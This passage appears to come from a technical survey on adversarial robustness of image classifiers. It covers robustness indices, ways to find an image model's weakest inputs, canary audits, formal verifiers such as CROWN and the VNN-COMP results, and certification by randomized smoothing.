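The index depends on the norm, the strength of the attacks and the other models in the pool. Adding a model that resists unusually large changes to a few images raises the frontier and lowers the other models' scores. It doesn't change their order, since all their scores are divided by the same number. Stronger attacks could change the order, but in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same at 4,000 passes as at 12,000.

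The index still reflects a choice about budgets, because it gives them all equal weight, including those large enough to change what a picture shows. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 16/255, robust accuracy is 50.9% for the made-up model A and 53.0% for model B. An index based on area therefore ranks B higher, although A is better at every budget up to about 9/255. A is the better choice for someone who cares only about changes too small to notice.

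A model also gets a separate score for each norm, and its rank can differ sharply from one norm to another. The table gives the ranks of four of the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Changes the model was trained to resist | Rank in ℓ0 | Rank in ℓ1 | Rank in ℓ2 | Rank in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

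### What the averages leave out

An optimality of 100% means only that an attack matches the best in its pool. If every attack in the pool fails for the same reason, the frontier will be far too high and the score won't show it. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool can't fairly test defences that hide or distort their gradients, because it contains only gradient attacks. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found that the strongest attacks of the time considerably overestimated the robustness of defences that combine several networks. Testing a new defence may require writing a new attack.

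The curves also cover only changes that the norms measure. Croce and colleagues suggested adding patches and combinations of norms to RobustBench. Scionis and colleagues could add such attacks to their pool, though they would need a common measure to compare them.

Averages also hide differences between images. A robust accuracy of 60% could mean 60% in every class, or 90% in half of the classes and 30% in the other half. Croce and colleagues found large differences between classes in CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ changes, with especially poor results for "deer". More robust models generally had smaller differences between classes, but some training methods increased them. Robustness curves have the same limitation, since two models can have identical curves but fail first on different images.

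## Finding the inputs where a model is weakest

Someone who wants to repair a model, or decide which of its answers to distrust, has to find the individual images on which it is weakest. Methods for finding them range from running one forward pass per image to retraining the whole model.

| Method | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | An image | Gap between the two highest logits | A score for ranking | 1 forward pass |
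| First-order distance | An image and the weights | Margin divided by its slope | Estimated distance to the boundary | 1 forward pass, and 1 backward pass per competing class |
| Neuron coverage | A set of test inputs | Which neurons they activate | Share of neurons tested | 1 forward pass per input |
| Minimum-norm attack | An image and the weights | Ever smaller successful perturbations | An adversarial example and an upper limit on the distance | Hundreds or thousands of passes |
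| Random sampling | An image and a noise level | The model's answers on noisy copies | Share of copies with the same answer | About 10,000 forward passes |
| Adversarial sparsity | An image and a budget | Attacks that control only part of the perturbation | How much control an attack needs | About 20,000 attack steps |
| Multi-level splitting | An image and a budget | Random samples with lower and lower margins | Probability of a rare error, with examples | Tens of millions of forward passes |
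| Canary audit | A training set and a training method | A model trained with some wrong labels | How easily an attack restores the right labels | Two training runs |

### Ranking images by their distance from an error

The first-order distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. It can rank images very differently from the margin alone, as these three made-up images show. Distances are ℓ∞, in units of 1/255.

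| Image | Margin | Sum of absolute slopes | First-order distance | Smallest perturbation an attack finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 60 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 150 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 20 | 11.5 | 8.0 |

Image C has the smallest margin, but its scores change so slowly that it is the furthest from the boundary. Image B has the largest margin but is the closest to the boundary. The attack's results differ from the first-order distances because the slopes change between the image and the boundary. For B and C, the attack proves that the boundary is closer than the estimate. For A, it may have missed a smaller perturbation. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest result for each image, as Scionis and colleagues do, makes this less likely.

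The margin would still be useful if it usually ranked images correctly by their distance from the decision boundary, since a deployed system could compute it for every input. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the larger margin is also further from the boundary. They define the margin as the gap between the two highest logits, which can be computed without the correct label.

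A margin threshold can separate vulnerable images from robust ones at every budget if and only if the model is margin-consistent, meaning that images closer to the decision boundary have smaller margins. To see why margin consistency is necessary, suppose the closer of two images has the larger margin. At a budget between their two distances, only the closer image is vulnerable, but any threshold that flags it also flags the other one, whose margin is smaller.

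Real models meet the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the FAB attack to estimate each image's distance. They compared the ranking by margin with the ranking by distance using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. A value of 0.75 means the margin puts about seven pairs out of eight in the right order.

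For the 30 consistent networks, a margin threshold that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged 12 to 33% of the robust ones. For the two exceptions, such a threshold flagged about 83% of the robust images, which makes the margin nearly useless. One of the exceptions had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the group, so a good benchmark score doesn't show that a model's margins are reliable. Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to directly move the decision boundary away from the training images, but this may not be the reason, because the ℓ2 version of one of them scored 0.66.

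Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that the margin works when the layers before the last one stretch small changes by about the same factor for every image. A low Lipschitz constant isn't enough, because it limits the stretching without making it equal across images. For the two exceptions, they used 5,000 images with known distances to train a small extra network that predicts the distance using the model's internal features. This raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62 and cut the false alarm rates to 51% and 33%.

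The margin is a poor guide to weak inputs for ordinary networks at 8/255, because nearly every image is vulnerable and there is little to rank. A margin threshold also does not reliably catch an attacker. FAB's examples had very small margins because they lay just across the decision boundary. But an attacker who knows about the threshold can push an example further into the wrong class, as Carlini and Wagner's attack can be set to do.

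### How often random noise changes the answer

Two images can be equally far from the nearest input that the model gets wrong, even though the model gets only a tiny fraction of the inputs around one image wrong and nearly half of those around the other. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) measures this difference by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. An image's average-case robustness is the probability that the model gives the noisy copy the same answer as the original.

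The direct way to estimate this probability is to classify about 10,000 noisy copies. Han and colleagues avoid most of that work by treating the model as linear near the image. With two classes, the probability is then

Φ( m(x) / (σ‖∇m(x)‖₂) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expression in brackets is the first-order ℓ2 distance divided by the noise level, so in this case the formula ranks images exactly as that distance does.

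The probability that noise leaves the prediction unchanged adds information when several wrong classes are close. Suppose the boundaries with "dog" and "deer" are each at a distance of σ. A noisy input stays on the right side of one boundary 84% of the time, but if the two boundaries are perpendicular, it stays on the right side of both only 71% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only for perpendicular boundaries, so Han and colleagues use a multivariate normal distribution that takes the angles into account.

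On 50 CIFAR-10 images, sampling took 19 minutes 56 seconds on a GPU and the linear formula took 2 seconds. A second version of the formula took 6 seconds. It averages the scores and slopes over five noisy copies, which makes it more accurate at higher noise levels. Both versions work best with low noise and with networks trained to be smooth. The model's softmax probability was a poor substitute. The least robust images often showed an object similar in colour to its background.

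An image with high average-case robustness can still be vulnerable to an attacker. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5. If the decision boundary is flat and 0.2 away, the model classifies 97.7% of noisy copies correctly, but an attacker can cause an error with a change only 1/28 as long as the noise. If the boundary is 0.6 away, the model misclassifies only one noisy copy in a billion.

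### Estimating one-in-a-billion failures

Random sampling will almost certainly miss an error that occurs on one in a billion inputs. If each sample has probability p of producing an error, the chance that N independent samples produce none is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about exp(−pN) for small p.

| Random samples | Expected errors | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 99.999% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |
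| 1 billion | 1 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 3 | 5% |

At 10,000 samples a second, drawing three billion samples for a single image takes three and a half days. Measuring the probability of an error with a relative standard error of 10% requires observing 100 errors, which takes about 100 billion samples, or 116 days.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

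1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations within the budget and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the 1,000 with the lowest margins. The highest margin among these becomes the current level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the budget or raises the margin above the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, where errors begin. Then multiply together the share that survived each round.

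A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine factors of one tenth. With 1,000 random steps per copy, estimating it takes about 80 million forward passes instead of 100 billion. The method also produces examples of the errors and needs no gradients.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 safety properties could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while ten billion random samples found none for eight of them. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

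Measuring the probability of error can also reveal changes in robustness that a yes-or-no test would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to resist input changes of up to 0.1. Errors became rarer for input changes of up to 0.2, but for those of up to 0.3 they began to increase after about 20 passes through the data.

If no error exists, the level never reaches zero and the search would go on forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in the MNIST experiment, and report it as zero. This result doesn't prove that the image is safe. Even if errors are that rare, an attacker may find one directly with a gradient attack. Webb and colleagues recommend the method mainly for errors that arise by chance.

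### Counting perturbations with an attack

*How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) estimates how common successful perturbations are by restricting an attacker instead of drawing samples. For an ℓ∞ budget, the method starts with a random pattern that moves each input value up or down by ε. PGD may then change the perturbation at m randomly chosen values. A binary search finds the smallest m that lets PGD cause an error, and averaging this m over 100 random patterns gives the image's adversarial sparsity. If successful perturbations are plentiful, one is usually close to any random pattern, so m is small. For an ℓ2 budget, the method measures the angle between a random direction and the nearest successful perturbation.

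On an undefended ResNet-18, the attacker needed to control only 57 of the 3,072 values on average. If the sign patterns that cause an error were scattered at random, they would make up fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of all patterns. They probably cluster, so this estimate is very rough, but it shows how a network can withstand random noise and still be easy to attack.

The measure covers only images on which an attack succeeds, and it doesn't simply follow robust accuracy.

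| CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Values the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no defence | 0% | 57 |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 47.2% | 277 |
| Larger network, improved adversarial training | 65.8% | 202 |

The larger network resists attack on more images, but the images on which it still fails have more successful perturbations around them. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training mostly protects images that were already nearly robust. This would remove the most robust images from the vulnerable group and lower the group's average robustness, even if no image had become weaker.

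Sparsity can also show whether a defence with zero robust accuracy offers any protection. Compressing images with JPEG before classification raised the ℓ∞ sparsity from 57 to 81, so it blocked some perturbations. The ℓ2 angle fell slightly, from 0.180 to 0.161 radians, which suggests no protection against ℓ2 perturbations. These results depend on PGD finding an error whenever one exists within the restricted set. If PGD often misses these errors, successful perturbations will seem rarer than they are.

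### Testing neurons like lines of code

Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests run, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. This measure doesn't work for neural networks, since processing a single image usually runs every line of the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) instead measures neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If three images together activate 30 of a network's 100 neurons, the coverage is 30%.

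The DeepXplore system detects likely errors without asking a person to label each new image. It compares several models trained for the same task, a method called differential testing. If one self-driving model steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. DeepXplore starts with an image on which the models agree and follows gradients to change it, trying to make one model disagree with the rest and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Users can restrict the changes, for example to lighting.

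DeepXplore found thousands of disagreements across 15 models for images, driving and malware detection, at a rate of about one per second on a laptop. In one case, darkening a road scene made a driving model turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left. The generated inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen ones.

The errors are real, but they don't show that coverage helped to find them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that they were more likely found by the search for disagreement, which is itself a kind of adversarial attack. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether higher coverage helps by generating test sets that increased it. These sets revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and led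 the model to predict a narrower range of classes.

Neuron coverage probably misses adversarial examples because it treats each neuron like a separate line of code, while an adversarial example usually works by slightly changing the activations of many neurons. The altered image can activate exactly the same neurons as the original, in which case adding it to the tests leaves coverage unchanged. A few strange images could also activate every neuron without being close to the inputs that matter.

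Differential testing is useful with or without coverage, but it only detects mistakes on which models disagree. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, and the method misses any that cause every model to make the same mistake.

### Weak classes and weak groups

Any of these per-image scores can be averaged over a class to show whether a model is more robust on some classes than others. Han and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 was much more robust to noise on frogs than on aeroplanes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a network was much more robust on sandals than on pullovers. The weakest class can depend on the test, so results for random noise don't show which class an attacker could attack most easily.

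Ngnawé and colleagues found that in margin-consistent models, the margins also reflected the differences between classes and ranked images well within each class. In a model with poor consistency, the correlation varied widely from class to class. A single threshold for such a model could catch most vulnerable cat images but miss many vulnerable ship images.

The same comparison works for groups that cut across classes, such as photographs taken at night, but a small group can look unusually weak or strong by chance. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 60% in every group. With 1,000 test images per group, as CIFAR-10 has for each class, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. With 50 images it is 6.9 points, and the worst of ten equally robust groups will typically appear about 11 points below average. An evaluator who finds a weak group should test it again on new images.

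### Planting wrong labels in the training data

All the methods so far test a finished model. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, instead change the training data to provoke failures. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual examples, called canaries, in the training data and check how much the model reveals about them. Jung and Szyller's audit has four main steps:

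1. **Selection.** Train a reference model on the original data. For every training image it gets right, compute m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁, the first-order estimate of the worst margin within the budget. Choose the 1% of training images with the lowest values, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10.
2. **Label flipping.** Replace each chosen image's correct label with the wrong class that the reference model scores highest. The image itself doesn't change.
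3. **Retraining.** Train a new model with the same defence on the altered data, and keep the canaries to which it gives the planted wrong label.
4. **Recovery.** Run a 20-step PGD attack on each of these canaries, aiming for the original, correct label. Record how many change back, and the smallest budget that is enough.

The table compares recovery with ordinary attack success, the share of correctly classified test images that an attack turns into errors. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. Randomised smoothing and CROWN-IBP both provide certificates guaranteeing that no change within a certain radius alters the answer. The perturbation limit was an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 for smoothing and an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 for the others.

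| Defence on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Ordinary attack success | Canaries given the wrong label | Share of those recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 8.3% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| CROWN-IBP | 15.3% | 32.8% | 31.7% |

The figures of 36.8% and 91.1% measure different things, although Jung and Szyller take the gap between them as evidence that standard evaluations miss serious weaknesses. Ordinary attack success is an average over all the test images that the model gets right, while the canaries come from the 1% of training images that looked closest to an error. An ordinary attack also changes the model's answer from right to wrong, whereas an attack on a canary changes it from wrong to right, on an image that still looks like its original class.

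The certified defences show a similar gap. With smoothing, the mean certified radius was 0.449 for regular examples and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, it was 0.0459 and 0.0090, or about 12/255 and 2/255. The gap is unsurprising because the canaries were selected for being near a boundary and then given a contradictory label. The audit found no violated certificate, since no attack changed a canary's answer within its certified radius. When the model gives a canary its planted label, however, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer throughout that radius.

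The audit can also include a refinement stage, which moves each canary towards the boundary with its correct class, stops just before the label changes, and retrains the model on the moved images. After two rounds, recovery rose from 64.3% to 73.8% for TRADES and from 26.9% to 41.8% for smoothing. Some of this increase probably follows directly from the procedure, which is designed to shorten the distance the attack has to cover.

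### Do mislabelled canaries say anything about natural inputs?

The best evidence comes from a control experiment on standard adversarial training. For each canary, Jung and Szyller picked an ordinary training image of the same class with a similar selection score, and left its label unchanged. The model still misclassified 119 of these 500 images as the class that the reference model had ranked second. The attack restored the correct label for 118 of the 119, with an average change of 2.8/255, compared with 3.9/255 for the canaries that recovered.

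Ordinary images therefore recovered even more easily than mislabelled ones. The sensitivity near the boundary existed without the wrong labels, which made the model misclassify images much more often and so provided more cases to test. The control still measures only wrong answers that become right. To study the usual threat, where right answers become wrong, an auditor could attack the matched images that the model classifies correctly and count how many become errors.

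Recovery also depends on how firmly the model has memorised the wrong label. In another experiment, the model learned the planted label for 25.0% of canaries when each appeared once in the training data, and for 60.2% when each appeared ten times. Recovery fell from 65.6% to 35.9%, although overall robust accuracy changed by only 2 points. This makes it hard to compare defences by their recovery rates. TRADES may have had the lowest rate of the three forms of adversarial training because the model trained with it learned nearly all the wrong labels, rather than because its boundaries were further away.

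The audit seems to measure a stable property of a training method. When Jung and Szyller repeated the selection with three different reference models, any two sets of 500 canaries shared only about 130 images, but recovery stayed between 89% and 90%. The result could matter to someone whose training data contains real labelling mistakes, since it shows how a defence handles them.

The first step of the audit is the most useful for finding weak natural images. Scoring all 50,000 training images took 26 seconds and attacking 500 canaries at eight budgets took 36 seconds, while each run of standard adversarial training took about 1 hour 22 minutes. An evaluator who already has a trained model can compute the same scores on correctly labelled images and attack the lowest-ranked ones without retraining the model.

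## Proving that no adversarial example lies near an input

When an attack on an image fails, an adversarial example may still exist. A verifier is a program that tries to rule this out by proving that the margin stays positive for every perturbation within the budget. If it succeeds, no attack within that budget can change the network's answer, including attacks not yet invented. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and the networks that are easiest to verify are usually less accurate.

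### Checking every case

A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so linear programming can quickly find the lowest margin among the inputs that produce any one combination of on/off states. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. A verifier therefore has to rule out most combinations without examining them.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended a standard linear-programming algorithm to prove that no adversarial example lies near an input. The solver gives each unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and looks for values that satisfy the network's equations and produce a forbidden network output. During the search, a unit's two variables may not match, for example with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, and the solver repairs these mismatches one at a time. After five repairs to the same unit, it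 splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the states of all the others. The solver either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists by reaching a contradiction in every case.

Katz and colleagues tested the solver on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved this property for 41 of the networks, which took 4.6 days in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

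Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input z can be anywhere between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Its output y then depends on a switch a, which is 0 or 1:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the first and last conditions force y to equal z. If a = 0, the middle two force y to be 0. A unit whose input can't change sign within the budget is called stable and needs no switch. Many units were stable, which let Tjeng and colleagues verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

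For one MNIST classifier, they found adversarial examples at ε = 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore exactly 95.62%. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed the limits l and u over all possible images instead of only those within the budget, the average rose to 58 seconds. The network had been trained to make verification easier, so these times don't apply to ordinary networks.

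### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that the problem is as hard as any other in NP, they translated 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

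Let true be 1 and false be 0, so that "not C" is 1 − C. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. Extra ReLUs ensure that only inputs very close to 0 or 1 count. A verifier that took polynomial time on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, which no known algorithm can do. This is a result about the worst case, and a particular trained network can be much easier.

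### Bounding the margin

A faster approach is to calculate a lower bound on the margin and hope that it is positive. Interval bounds are the simplest kind. They give each value in the network a lowest and a highest possible level, and carry these ranges forward one layer at a time. Take the network

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1,

where a positive score is correct and the input is (1, 0). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3. Each ReLU then receives a number between 0.4 and 1.6, so the interval bound on the score is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. This proves nothing, because the true minimum may be higher. The first ReLU receives 0.4 only when x₂ is −0.3, and the second only when x₂ is 0.3, so they can't both be at their lowest.

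Tracking the linear expressions keeps this information. Both ReLUs always receive positive numbers, so both stay active and the score is

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1.

The lowest value of x₁ is 0.7, so the score is at least 0.4 and the input is safe.

Unstable units need an approximation. CROWN, a method for computing linear bounds, encloses each one between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

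where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN starts from the margin and works back towards the input, replacing each unstable ReLU with whichever line keeps the result a valid lower bound. This leaves a linear function of the input. For an ℓ∞ budget, its minimum is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of its absolute slopes. The first-order estimate of the worst margin has the same form, but CROWN's result is a guarantee.

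The classifier that PGD fooled at ε = 0.2 in the worked example shows how much α matters. Its margin is

8.8 − 10x₁ − 5x₂ + 8·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.1),

and the original input is (0.5, 0.5). At ε = 0.15, the ReLU receives a number between −0.4 and 0.2, so it is unstable. Replacing it with the lower line gives a bound of −0.95 for α = 0 and −0.25 for α = 1. With α = 0.625, the terms in x₂ cancel, leaving 3.3 − 5x₁. This is at least 0.05, so the input is safe at ε = 0.15. The nearest error is in fact at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.16. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes.

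In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave the bound below zero. Branch and bound then splits an unstable unit into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each separately. In the example, the margin is 8.8 − 10x₁ − 5x₂ when the unit is off and −2x₁ + 3x₂ when it is on. Over the whole permitted square, their minimums are −0.95 and −0.25. The verifier also has to use the condition that x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.1 when the unit is off and at least 1.1 when it is on. Both minimums then rise to 0.05. β-CROWN includes such conditions when it computes bounds.

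If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits another unit, so at worst it still has to examine 2ⁿ cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as a version of the same procedure that doesn't prioritise cases.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same problems with comparable hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools from 11 teams in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eight teams took part the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

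The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The table shows some of the winner's results.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
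| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers, ε = 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers were much harder to verify, even though they are tiny and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

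One entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branching contributes. It runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, but never splits a unit. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, and none on the CIFAR-100 networks. The problem set exaggerates the gap on those networks, because its designers removed every image that basic CROWN could verify.

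Verifiers can also have bugs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but the organisers had penalised it for ten answers on other tests. False proofs are hard to detect on the transformer problems, because their designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. ACT's result is therefore hard to trust without an independent check. Another test contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on it, and a tool called NeuralSAT received eight. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that others can check.

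### The accuracy cost of easy proofs

Proofs are easier if training takes the bounds into account. Certified training computes a lower bound on each margin during training and adjusts the weights to raise it. This favours weights that keep the bounds tight, which limits the functions the network can learn.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained them with MTL-IBP, a recent method that combines the loss on adversarial examples with a loss based on interval bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

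| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

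Ordinary training gives about 95% on CIFAR-10, so clean accuracy falls by roughly 10 points at 2/255 and nearly 40 at 8/255. The certified accuracy of 35.5% is also well below the 53.4% average for robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard under attack at 8/255. Part of that gap may come from the measurements, since a model's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack.

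The undecided images can also make it unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%, so the wide network may be more robust even though its certified accuracy is lower. The 2,994 undecided cases across all six networks took about 35 days of computing time.

### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

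Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's layers. They start with any classifier f and build a new one, g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that f gives most often. If f gives the top class to noisy copies of x with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

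R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is about 0.32.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The top class loses the most votes if f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. In that case, its probability after the move is

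Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which falls to one half when ‖δ‖₂ = R. In the example, the flat boundary is 0.32 from the image, and a perturbation of that length puts the centre of the cloud exactly on it. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes. The theorem makes no assumptions about how f works, so f can be a network of any size. No method that knows only p and σ can guarantee a larger radius.

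Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it to calculate the radius. Otherwise, give no certificate.

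If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the top class, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.316. If only 1,000 copies are used and 900 get the top class, the limit is about 0.87 and the radius about 0.28. Large radii need many samples even if f never makes a mistake. With σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.80 from 10,000 copies and 0.95 from 100,000.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image separately, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can exploit this rule with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius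 that brings the vote close to a tie. The system would then often decline to answer, but it would rarely give a wrong answer.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, smoothing beat an earlier certified-training method at all but the smallest radii, even when both used the same small network design. They attribute this to the earlier method's tendency to reduce many of the network's filters to zero.

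### Removing the noise before classifying

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) adds a step that removes the noise before classification, so the classifier can be an ordinary one trained on clean images. This step uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to recover pictures from noisy versions. The theorem still holds because it applies to any f, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

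Diffusion models learn from images that are scaled by √αₜ and have noise of variance 1 − αₜ added, where αₜ gets smaller as the noise level t rises. (This α is unrelated to CROWN's slope.) To match noise of standard deviation σ, Carlini and colleagues choose the level at which

(1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ².

Carlini and colleagues multiply the noisy image by √αₜ, denoise it and classify the result. An image generator normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps, but a single step was more accurate and much faster. They suggest that the extra steps lose information about the original image because each one adds some new noise.

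The table compares the two methods on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the one listed.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues: certified | Cohen and colleagues: unchanged images | Carlini and colleagues: certified | Carlini and colleagues: unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
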